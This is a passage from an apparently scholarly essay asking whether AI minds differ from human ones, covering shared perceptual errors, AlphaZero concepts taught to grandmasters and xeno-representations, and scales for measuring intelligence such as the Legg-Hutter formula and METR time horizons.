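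Wrong answers usually reveal more about how a system works than right ones, because there are many ways to be wrong. If Claude Opus 4.6 mistakes the same silhouettes for the same objects as people do, that is a reason to suspect it relies on similar features of their outlines. It is not proof, since some silhouettes are ambiguous, and any system that had learned what the objects look like might confuse them. Athreya and Malladi state that human-like answers do not imply human-like mechanisms.

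The reverse also happens. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the CLIP network's pictures, its errors changed noticeably, although its internal connections stayed exactly the same. Another example is in Athreya and Malladi's results for the chatbot LLaVA-1.5, which processes pictures with a CLIP network and passes the result to a language model. On silhouettes, its κ against people was 0.452, almost identical to the 0.453 of the CLIP network that they tested separately. When they asked for the odd one out of three objects, the separate CLIP network agreed with people 50% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 agreed only 32% of the time, less than the 39% that a program could have got by always giving the same answer. The two CLIP networks were not identical, and LLaVA-1.5 had the harder task of reading a numbered display. Still, the chatbot probably had useful information about the objects and lost it while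 producing an answer.

Two systems with similar representations can still make different errors, because their answers also depend on the input and on every later step of processing.

Each version of the difference claim therefore needs its own evidence. Someone using an AI system in place of human viewers, for example to check whether a chart is readable, needs to know what errors it makes on that kind of chart but can ignore its inner workings. Those workings matter more for predicting how the system will behave in untested situations, because two systems that agree on every test so far may differ on the next one.

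### The influence of human text

Almost all the evidence in this debate about the inner workings of language models comes from systems that learned from human writing, so we should expect them to have picked up human categories, methods and some mistakes. When a language model resembles a person, there are at least two possible explanations. Any intelligent system might develop the same trait, because the world has a structure that every mind must learn, or the model might have copied the trait from us.

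The workspace finding could have either explanation. Any system that does many things at once may need a place where information becomes widely available. But human writing largely records thoughts that people can report, so a model might develop a store of reportable thoughts simply from learning to produce such writing. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could look for a workspace in a capable system that had never learned from human language.

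The Platonic hypothesis faces a similar problem. Its supporters find the agreement between vision and language models impressive because the models learned from such different data. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they photograph and write about many of the same things, so the models could agree because both learned what people find worth recording.

DINOv2 provides some evidence that not all human-like behaviour is copied. It learned from pictures without captions, yet its κ of 0.441 on silhouettes was almost as high as that of CLIP, which was trained with captions. So a network does not need human language to find roughly the same silhouettes hard as people do. But DINOv2 still learned from photographs taken by people, and Athreya and Malladi had to use labelled examples to turn its representations into answers.

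Chatbots add a further complication, because developers train them to play a particular character. Pierucci and colleagues describe two views of what this means. On the first, proposed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and other characters. Further training then selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant that people can understand in more or less human psychological terms. On the second, the underlying model is an agent in its own right that only acts the part, and its own psychology could be completely alien. It is hard to tell which view is right by talking to the chatbot, because it would talk like a person in either case.

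Differences are somewhat more informative than similarities. If a system still makes errors that humans don't after learning from billions of pages of human writing, a system with less human training would probably differ from us even more. This isn't certain, because some of a language model's oddities may come from the text, which leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and touching things. A robot that learned from its own experience might lack those oddities but have others.

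Findings about current models are therefore useful evidence about the kind of machines companies are building now, but much weaker evidence about machine minds in general, including ones that learn mainly from simulations, experiments or each other.

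## Whether machines could have thoughts that humans cannot

People can describe the errors and methods they have found in current AI systems, however strange these are. A much stronger version of the difference claim is that a machine could grasp a wider range of concepts than humans can, including some that no human could ever understand, no matter how much time, paper or explanation they had.

People often call machine minds alien in weaker senses that don't require them to have thoughts humans cannot have. Pierucci and colleagues collect several of these uses. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an alien mind because of its unfamiliar origin and uneven abilities. Other researchers worry that an AI might have alien goals, though people could still state those goals in ordinary words. Artiles and colleagues apply the word to research ideas that make sense but that no existing group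 of scientists is likely to come up with. Scientists can still understand and test these ideas.

### Faster minds and deeper minds

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a human but much faster. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like, but he illustrated the difference by asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give a greatly sped-up dog's mind any human insight.

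Most people would agree with Vinge that a dog could not reach human insights just by thinking faster. Even with unlimited time, it would not discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, so speed does not remove every limit on a mind. But the example does not show that humans have limits of the same sort. Dogs cannot write, follow a written procedure or learn a new notation. Someone who thinks these abilities put every idea within human reach can accept Vinge's point about dogs without accepting that some thoughts are beyond us.

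In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) borrowed Chalmers's term AI+ but wanted to rely less on a single scale of intelligence. He counted a system as AI+ only if engineers could not get it just by making a human-level AI faster or larger, or by running more copies of it. This excludes speed and collective superintelligence and leaves something close to Bostrom's quality superintelligence.

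Shanahan also proposed that an AI without our biological heritage could do without the division between subject and object, a limitation he thinks is built into human minds. Anyone who can distinguish how things seem from how they are can wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything is an illusion. That thought suggests an inner self cut off from an outer world, and it leads to problems that philosophers have not solved, such as how a brain gives rise to experience.

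This is a weak example of a thought that humans cannot have. Shanahan describes it in ordinary English, finds hints of it in Wittgenstein's later philosophy and in Zen Buddhism, and says it may be rash to insist that no human could achieve it. He says our difficulty comes from an ingrained habit, not a missing concept. If he is right, his AI+ would have a healthier attitude to an old problem, and people could understand that attitude even if few could adopt it.

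### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds cannot form a concept of that property. Philosophers call this limit cognitive closure. A mind is closed to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. In a 1991 passage that Shanahan quotes, McGinn writes that we are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from the idea we need, because of the way we have to form concepts and develop theories.

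McGinn could be right, since nothing guarantees that human brains can understand everything about themselves. His evidence is that philosophers keep returning to the same few unsatisfactory answers. But people have solved other problems after centuries of failure, and the philosophers' lack of success also fits Shanahan's view that the question itself is confused.

Even if McGinn is right about humans, he has given no reason to think a machine would do better. The claim that machines could have thoughts we cannot requires both that human minds have a limit and that a machine without that limit is possible.

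### The universality argument

The main argument against such a gap comes from Turing's work on computation. A Turing machine follows rules that a person could follow with pen and paper, so it seems that a patient enough person could do whatever a computer does:

1. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
2. Everything a machine mind does is a computation.
3. So a person with enough time and paper can carry out everything a machine mind does.
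4. So a machine can have no thought that a person could not also have, and its only advantage is speed.

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan gave a version of this argument in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Once a computer can do a few basic operations, it can be programmed to do any calculation that any other computer can do. Egan's 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to events in real time, if he was willing to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspected that minds have a similar threshold, and that humans crossed it when they mastered abstract reasoning. Billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that we don't, but he thought we could follow their explanations with enough patience and a large enough notebook.

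The physicist David Deutsch's version of universality is about explanation instead of calculation. On this view, some minds are universal explainers, which can understand and explain any other mind of an equivalent class. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to the way any universal Turing machine can simulate any other.

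"Enough time" can mean far longer than a human life. Suppose a computer does a trillion steps a second. A person who does one step a second, without ever sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to do what the computer does in one second. In 80 years of non-stop work, she would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which the computer does in a four-hundredth of a second. If everybody on Earth shared the trillion steps equally, they could finish in about two minutes, but only if nobody had to wait for anyone else's result.

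The argument is about what people could do in principle, so these numbers do not refute it. But saying that a machine would "only" be faster understates the practical difference, because no actual person could finish a thought that takes 31,700 years.

### Carrying out a procedure and understanding it

A deeper problem with the argument is that even a person who lived for ever could carry out a machine's computation without understanding the result. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level and has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Networks of this type do roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each symbol they read, so a person who did one operation a second would need at least 17 years to work out a single move. She could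 do this without knowing that she was playing chess, and she would not know why the excellent move she had found was good.

A person who works through a machine's computation by hand is in the same position as the man in Searle's Chinese room. Searle would say that neither she nor the computer understands anything, so the machine has no thoughts for her to share. According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole system and not to her. Neither view implies that a person who can carry out everything a machine mind does can also think everything it thinks.

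A contributor to *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, an online discussion of Egan's view, similarly argues that if understanding something takes more storage than a human brain has, no unaided human will ever completely understand it, although a larger system that includes a human might.

Egan and Deutsch could accept all this and argue instead that people have general tools for understanding as well as for following rules. That may be true, but Turing's result does not prove it, because the result is about following rules. Egan said only that he suspected it was true.

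*Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* also objects that this fallback relies on a lucky coincidence. It would be surprising if the level of intelligence that let our ancestors build an agricultural civilisation happened to be exactly the level at which a mind can understand everything. A defender could reply that perhaps the ability to pass on ideas in language and build on them without limit made civilisation possible and also makes a mind universal. This would explain the coincidence, but it assumes that building on ideas without limit eventually leads to every idea, which is the point in dispute.

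### What notes and tools can do

Conceptual reach includes what a mind can understand with aids, so our limited memory does not by itself show that an idea is beyond us. An aid counts only if it helps a person understand the idea, not if it merely stores information and does the work for her.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. Someone understands a series of observations if she has a much shorter account from which she could reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, a person who knows the equation for a swinging pendulum and its starting position does not need a long table of its position at each moment. The short account also has to make sense to the person who uses it, since compressing a computer file does not help anyone understand what is in it.

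Notes seem to help when an idea can be divided into parts that are each small enough to grasp. People can hold only about four or five items in mind at once, but they can name a complicated thing and then treat it as one item. A chess player who has learned what a pin is sees one feature of the board where a beginner sees three pieces and several rules. With paper, teachers and enough time, people can build very elaborate ideas this way.

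The method would fail for an idea that had no short account and did not break into manageable parts. Length alone could put an explanation out of practical reach. Someone who read a page every two minutes, for eight hours a day, would read about 5 million pages in 60 years. But a longer life would solve that problem, so it is another case of speed. An idea would be beyond human reach in the stronger sense if a person could read every page of the explanation, remember where everything was, and still not see how it fitted together. Nobody knows whether such ideas exist.

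More powerful tools do not settle whether machines could have thoughts that humans cannot, because the more of the work a tool does, the less its success depends on the user's understanding. Pierucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that a system of around ten thousand AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI also provided a version of the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians could come to trust such a proof without understanding why it works, and Pierucci and colleagues ask whether this will become common as machines make more discoveries. Trusting a proof in this way would not by itself show that machines had thoughts that humans cannot have, since mathematicians might come to understand the proof later.

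### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Chess is a good place to look for evidence, because people have studied it for centuries and machines have played it better than any human for decades. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found that many human chess concepts corresponded closely to patterns in its network. AlphaZero must have developed these independently, although in a game that people invented.

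The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied provides evidence for the opposite view. From its early layers, they could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. But the drop in accuracy shows only that those layers no longer store the human concept in a form that the test can detect. The network may have replaced the concept with something people have never thought of, or may have already used the information and discarded it.

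Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether people could learn ideas that AlphaZero had and they lacked. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version might have learned something there that the weaker one had not. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal activity during the continuation it preferred with its activity during inferior ones. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

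*v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup>

at every move *t*, where *z*<sup>+</sup> is the activity in the preferred continuation and *z*<sup>−</sup> the activity in an inferior one. They also required *v* to be as sparse as possible, which means that most of its weights are zero. Such a *v* picks out something that the preferred continuation has more of throughout, or less of if the inequality is reversed. They treated each one as a candidate concept.

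Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. For the first, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on examples of a concept helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest, because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's own games better than they fitted games between human grandmasters. About 1.7% of the original candidates survived both filters.

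Four leading grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

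| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so this seemingly wasteful detour made it worthwhile for White to give up a queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying, and two of four new ones afterwards.

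The results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would rise about once in 18 tries. Schut and colleagues use a test that also accounts for the size of the changes, and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. They call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions, so part of the gain may have come from realising that the puzzles had counterintuitive answers.

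An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), concludes that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That seems right for some of the concepts the grandmasters studied, but it does not follow for all of that knowledge, because the researchers tested only concepts that survived their filters and that they could express as a sparse list of weights. A more complicated concept might have been harder to teach, or they might never have found it.

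The discarded candidates are not evidence of ideas humans cannot grasp either, since many were familiar or useless. The filter selected concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn, whether or not people would find them easy, which makes the grandmasters' success more impressive than if the researchers had chosen concepts for being accessible to humans. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve could have been beyond them, but with only about four puzzles per concept before and after, bad luck is at least as good an explanation.

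The study also raises the question of what counts as having learned a concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and that their own descriptions may not fully capture it. A grandmaster may have learned to find the right kind of move without being able to say what kind it is. People often know things this way, as when they recognise a face they could not describe.

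### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state in general terms the hope that people can learn whatever machines know. They write about mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain neural networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. They call a concept alien if a machine uses it but nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. Mechanistic interpretability could not fully explain a network that relied heavily on alien concepts.

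Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism has two versions. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided its knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is the same claim about most of the important behaviour. Both allow people as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

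Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either version is true. They call the principle a conjecture and ask other researchers to state it precisely, then prove or refute it. They argue that interpretability research can succeed only if some version of the principle holds, but this is not evidence that one does.

Another serious gap is that nobody has defined "explanatory complexity class". If a machine had ideas that people could not understand, a defender of the principle could say that the machine belonged to a higher class, and then no discovery could refute the principle. The missing definition also weakens the comparison with universal computers. Turing defined a computing machine exactly, so mathematicians can prove what such machines can do, but there is no comparable definition of an explaining machine.

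The weak version is easier to believe but may leave out what matters most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the word "most" in this version could refer to the share of a network's behaviour that people can account for statistically. Suppose grandmasters could explain 95% of a chess engine's moves. Those would probably be moves strong human players would also make, and the engine's advantage might lie almost entirely in the other 5%.

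### The search for xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking directly for ideas that people lack. They use the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a language model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. Their main formal argument is about how many distinctions are possible.

At any moment, the internal state of a network is a list of numbers. Any set of possible states defines a property, that of being in one of those states. If there are infinitely many possible states, then by Georg Cantor's theorem there are more such sets than states, and too many to fit in a numbered list, even an infinite one. But a description in English, mathematics or computer code is a finite string of symbols, and all finite strings can be listed in order. So there are more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description.

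Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states. If it has *N* states, it has 2<sup>*N*</sup> properties, and the problem is how long their descriptions must be. Ten switches have 1,024 possible states and therefore 2<sup>1,024</sup> properties. With an alphabet of 100 characters, each property can have its own description of at most 155 characters. With 40 switches, most properties would need descriptions more than 150 billion characters long.

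The mathematics is correct, but it does not show that any trained model contains a xeno-representation, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in what the model does. A pointer that can stop anywhere on a dial also has infinitely many possible positions, and so has properties that no finite description covers, but that is no reason to think the dial has thoughts beyond our understanding. The argument also applies to human brains, which have an enormous number of possible states.

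The infinite version of the argument also seems not to apply to real models, because a trained model is a finite program. One can describe any distinction the model uses by giving the program and saying which part of its activity to measure, so every representation it uses has a finite description. That description may be extremely long and may not help anyone understand what the model is doing, but the size of infinite sets has no bearing on whether a person could find a better one.

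Pierucci and colleagues treat the existence of xeno-representations as a question for experiments. They note that interpretability researchers mostly find familiar concepts inside models, but usually start with a familiar concept, such as refusing a request, and search for a matching pattern. They compare this to the puzzle of why nobody has found aliens in such a large universe. The familiar results may reflect how researchers search more than what the models contain.

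They therefore suggest starting from the model. Researchers would look for a pattern of activity that recurs in many contexts, then strengthen or remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changed consistently. To check that the change was specific to this pattern, they would compare it with the effects of equally large changes in random directions. They would also choose their predictions using one set of data and test them on another, to guard against coincidences. They would try to interpret the pattern only after these tests. It would be a candidate xeno-representation if its effects were reliable but every attempt to label it was poor or unstable.

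So far, the examples are all hypothetical. In one, a single pattern in a model responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in a piece of music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program. A person might say that all of these overturn an expectation, but the model might be tracking something more specific. Another example is a point halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This point exists because one can average any two lists of numbers, but it matters only if the model uses it.

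Even a real xeno-representation might not be beyond human reach. Pierucci and colleagues define the term by the concepts people have available, and people acquire new ones. Nobody in the year 1000 had the concept of an imaginary number, and students now learn it at school. Some of AlphaZero's ideas might have qualified as xeno-representations until the grandmasters learned them. Pierucci and colleagues hope that researchers could progress from locating a representation to translating parts of it and eventually understanding it. A successful search would show that machines have concepts we lack, but not that we could never acquire them.

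### Results that would favour each side

To find evidence that a machine can have concepts humans cannot learn, researchers could combine the search for xeno-representations with the AlphaZero teaching experiment. They would look for a pattern that reliably affected a model's behaviour but that nobody could label, then try to teach it to people through examples. This would require many more participants than Schut and colleagues had, a comparison group, and several teaching methods. The researchers would also give the same examples to a second AI system that lacked the concept, to check that the concept could be learned from them. If the second system learned to handle new cases and people still could not after years of trying, the concept would probably be beyond human reach, though a better teacher might still succeed.

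If people did learn the concept, that would support the optimists' view only for that concept. Repeated successes would be more persuasive, especially with concepts that researchers had chosen because no label fit them. A mathematical proof of explanatory universality would cover all concepts, but someone would first have to define the classes of mind it applied to and show that humans belonged to one of them.

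Researchers could also test the distinction between a faster mind and a greater one, which Vinge illustrated with the example of a dog. They could give experts an hour, a day or a month to solve problems that a machine finds easy, and let them use notes and any software that did not solve the problem for them. If the experts' scores kept rising towards the machine's with more time, that would suggest the machine's advantage was speed. If their scores levelled off far below the machine's, they would be missing something that time did not supply, though they might need a better explanation rather than a greater mind. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed amount of time to study, and think that unlimited time might have led to deeper insights.

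## What it takes to measure one intelligence as greater than another

People who say that machines will be more intelligent than humans rarely say on what scale. They might mean only that machines would rank higher, that they would be ahead by some amount, or that they would have ten or a thousand times as much intelligence, and each of these claims needs a different kind of scale.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

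An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may have lost by an inch or by a mile. On an interval scale, differences can also be compared, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale has a zero that means none of the quantity being measured, so ratios stay the same whatever the unit. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or feet.

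The simplest superiority claim, that a machine is more intelligent than a person, requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that the machine is ten times more intelligent requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no intelligence.

IQ scores can't show how many times more intelligent one person is than another. Test designers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and spread the ranks along a bell curve with an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people her age. It doesn't mean that she has 1.3 times the average person's intelligence, because the designers could have set the average at 0 or 500 without losing any information.

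IQ scores also stop corresponding to ranks among humans above about 195. On the bell curve, about one person in 8 billion would score higher than that, and there are only about 8 billion people, so an IQ of 1,000 would not describe any human rank. Giving machines an IQ test doesn't solve this problem, because a machine with a high score may lack the other abilities that usually accompany high scores in people.

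Speed has a ratio scale because time has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that a machine is "a thousand times faster than a person." Calling it "a thousand times smarter" has no clear meaning until someone defines such a scale for intelligence.

### How weights decide a ranking

Even a plain ranking is hard to get when intelligence covers many tasks. Suppose three systems take the same three tests, each marked out of 100:

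| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Plain average | Average if task 3 counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 66.7 | 48 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 72 |

A beats B on the plain average but loses when the third task counts for 60% and the others for 20% each. The ranking flips when the weight on the third task passes three sevenths, or about 43%. The scores don't determine which weights to use. If the third task were noticing one's own mistakes, a hospital might give it most of the weight, while a company that wanted ideas for advertisements might hardly care about it. Treating ten marks on one task as equal to ten marks on another, as both averages do, is also a choice.

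C is at least as good as B on every task and better on two, so it scores higher than B whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive. Economists call this relation weak dominance. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, apply it to choices made without knowing the true state of the world. Nearly everyone agrees that a decision maker should reject an option if another is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. Usually none of the remaining options is best, because different options do best in different states. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, similarly defines one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the tasks the other can and some more.

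Dominance is a safe test, but it often gives no answer, as with A and B. It also becomes harder to satisfy as the list of tasks grows, since a single exception is enough to fail it. DeepMind's "superhuman" level, which requires a system to outperform everyone, comes close to a dominance test. By a strict version of the test, humans are not more intelligent than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees do better at a few specific things. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts this but argues that such exceptions stop mattering at some point, because humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. This is a good reply if the worry is about power, but it still relies on a weighting chosen for that purpose, since it gives most of the weight to the abilities that bring power.

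Some researchers think that no weighting could be right. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls them pluralists and contrasts them with realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity that every system has to some degree. The pluralists' best example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. The same method would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Neither method is better overall, so pluralists conclude that comparing the intelligence of such different systems is meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise reject the idea that all intelligent beings fall on a single scale.

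Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligence, as strong pluralism holds, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Strong pluralism also claims more than the ant example requires. A navigator that could use both methods, and switch to the right one, would do at least as well as the ant in the desert and better in the forest. So some very different systems can be compared, even if many can't.

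### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid an arbitrary list of tasks by including every task a computer could set. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The agent, *π*, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, *μ*, is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a cleverer agent will notice and change its guess.

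*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1, so that no single environment can dominate the sum. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.

The remaining term, 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>, is the weight. *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits would produce them. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

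Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 for the fifth. An agent that expected 58 would usually do badly in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

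The measure gives sensible rankings in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the best expected reward. No program can calculate *K* in general, so nobody could build AIXI or work out an agent's exact score, although researchers could estimate a score by testing the agent in a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised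 for processing sensory input.

A machine could beat people on Υ by being better at an enormous number of tiny abstract games, which should worry anyone who wants to use the measure to support the superiority claim. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief behind this weighting, that simple environments are more likely to be the real one, and they think "simplicity" is too vague a word to support the argument. Kolmogorov complexity makes the word precise, but only relative to a chosen computer.

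### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter fix by choosing a particular universal Turing machine as the reference machine. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator added. Switching machines therefore changes *K* by at most the length of the translator, however complicated the thing described.

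In the Legg-Hutter formula, however, *K* is an exponent, so a 100-bit translator could change the weight of an environment by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much this can distort scores in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. In one possible environment, an agent that goes left on its first move gets the maximum reward for ever, and an agent that goes right gets nothing for ever. Somebody could design a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts by going left would then score above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right would score below 0.001, whatever else it can do. If AIXI, as defined on an ordinary machine, happened to go right, it would rank among the least intelligent agents possible by this measure.

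They prove more generally that for any agent a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. On one such machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the maximum score. The paper, which Hutter co-wrote, calls the measure he had proposed with Legg "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people kept to simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Even if one required the machine to have a short translator to and from some standard machine, someone would still have to choose the standard. The result shows that choosing a machine implicitly chooses weights, just as a choice of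 weights decided between A and B, but it doesn't show that every use of the measure is worthless.

The universal approach cannot rank agents by dominance either, because Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other if every computable environment counts. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, one environment leads both to that point, then forever rewards an agent that does what the first one does and punishes any other action. Another environment favors the second agent in the same way. Dominance can rank agents only if someone first excludes some environments, so even the strictest comparison requires a decision about which tasks matter.

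### Time horizons

Practical measures start from a limited set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can do. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

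To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then run each model about eight times on every task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. A curve of this kind can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 1. The model would then succeed on half of the two-hour tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone could safely hand the model two hours of work.

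*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a new set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the old ones. By May, METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

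The limit arises because researchers can locate the point at which a model succeeds half the time only if they have some tasks that it mostly completes and some longer ones that it mostly fails. The tasks in the original set ran from one second to 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point lies somewhere beyond them, and any estimate of its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of results.

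A time horizon has a true zero, so we can say that one model's horizon is twice another's, but it doesn't follow that the first model is twice as intelligent. That would require equal ratios of task length to correspond to equal ratios of intelligence, and nobody has given a reason to think they do.

The measure also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. This is true enough of the software tasks to produce a useful curve, but it fails elsewhere. A person might need a month to add a million numbers by hand, so a calculator with a data cable would have a horizon of at least a month on a set of addition tasks. A horizon therefore depends on both the model and the set of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the restriction to software and research an important limitation, because AI abilities vary greatly between types of task.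 It looks for similar trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though much of the data there is less robust.

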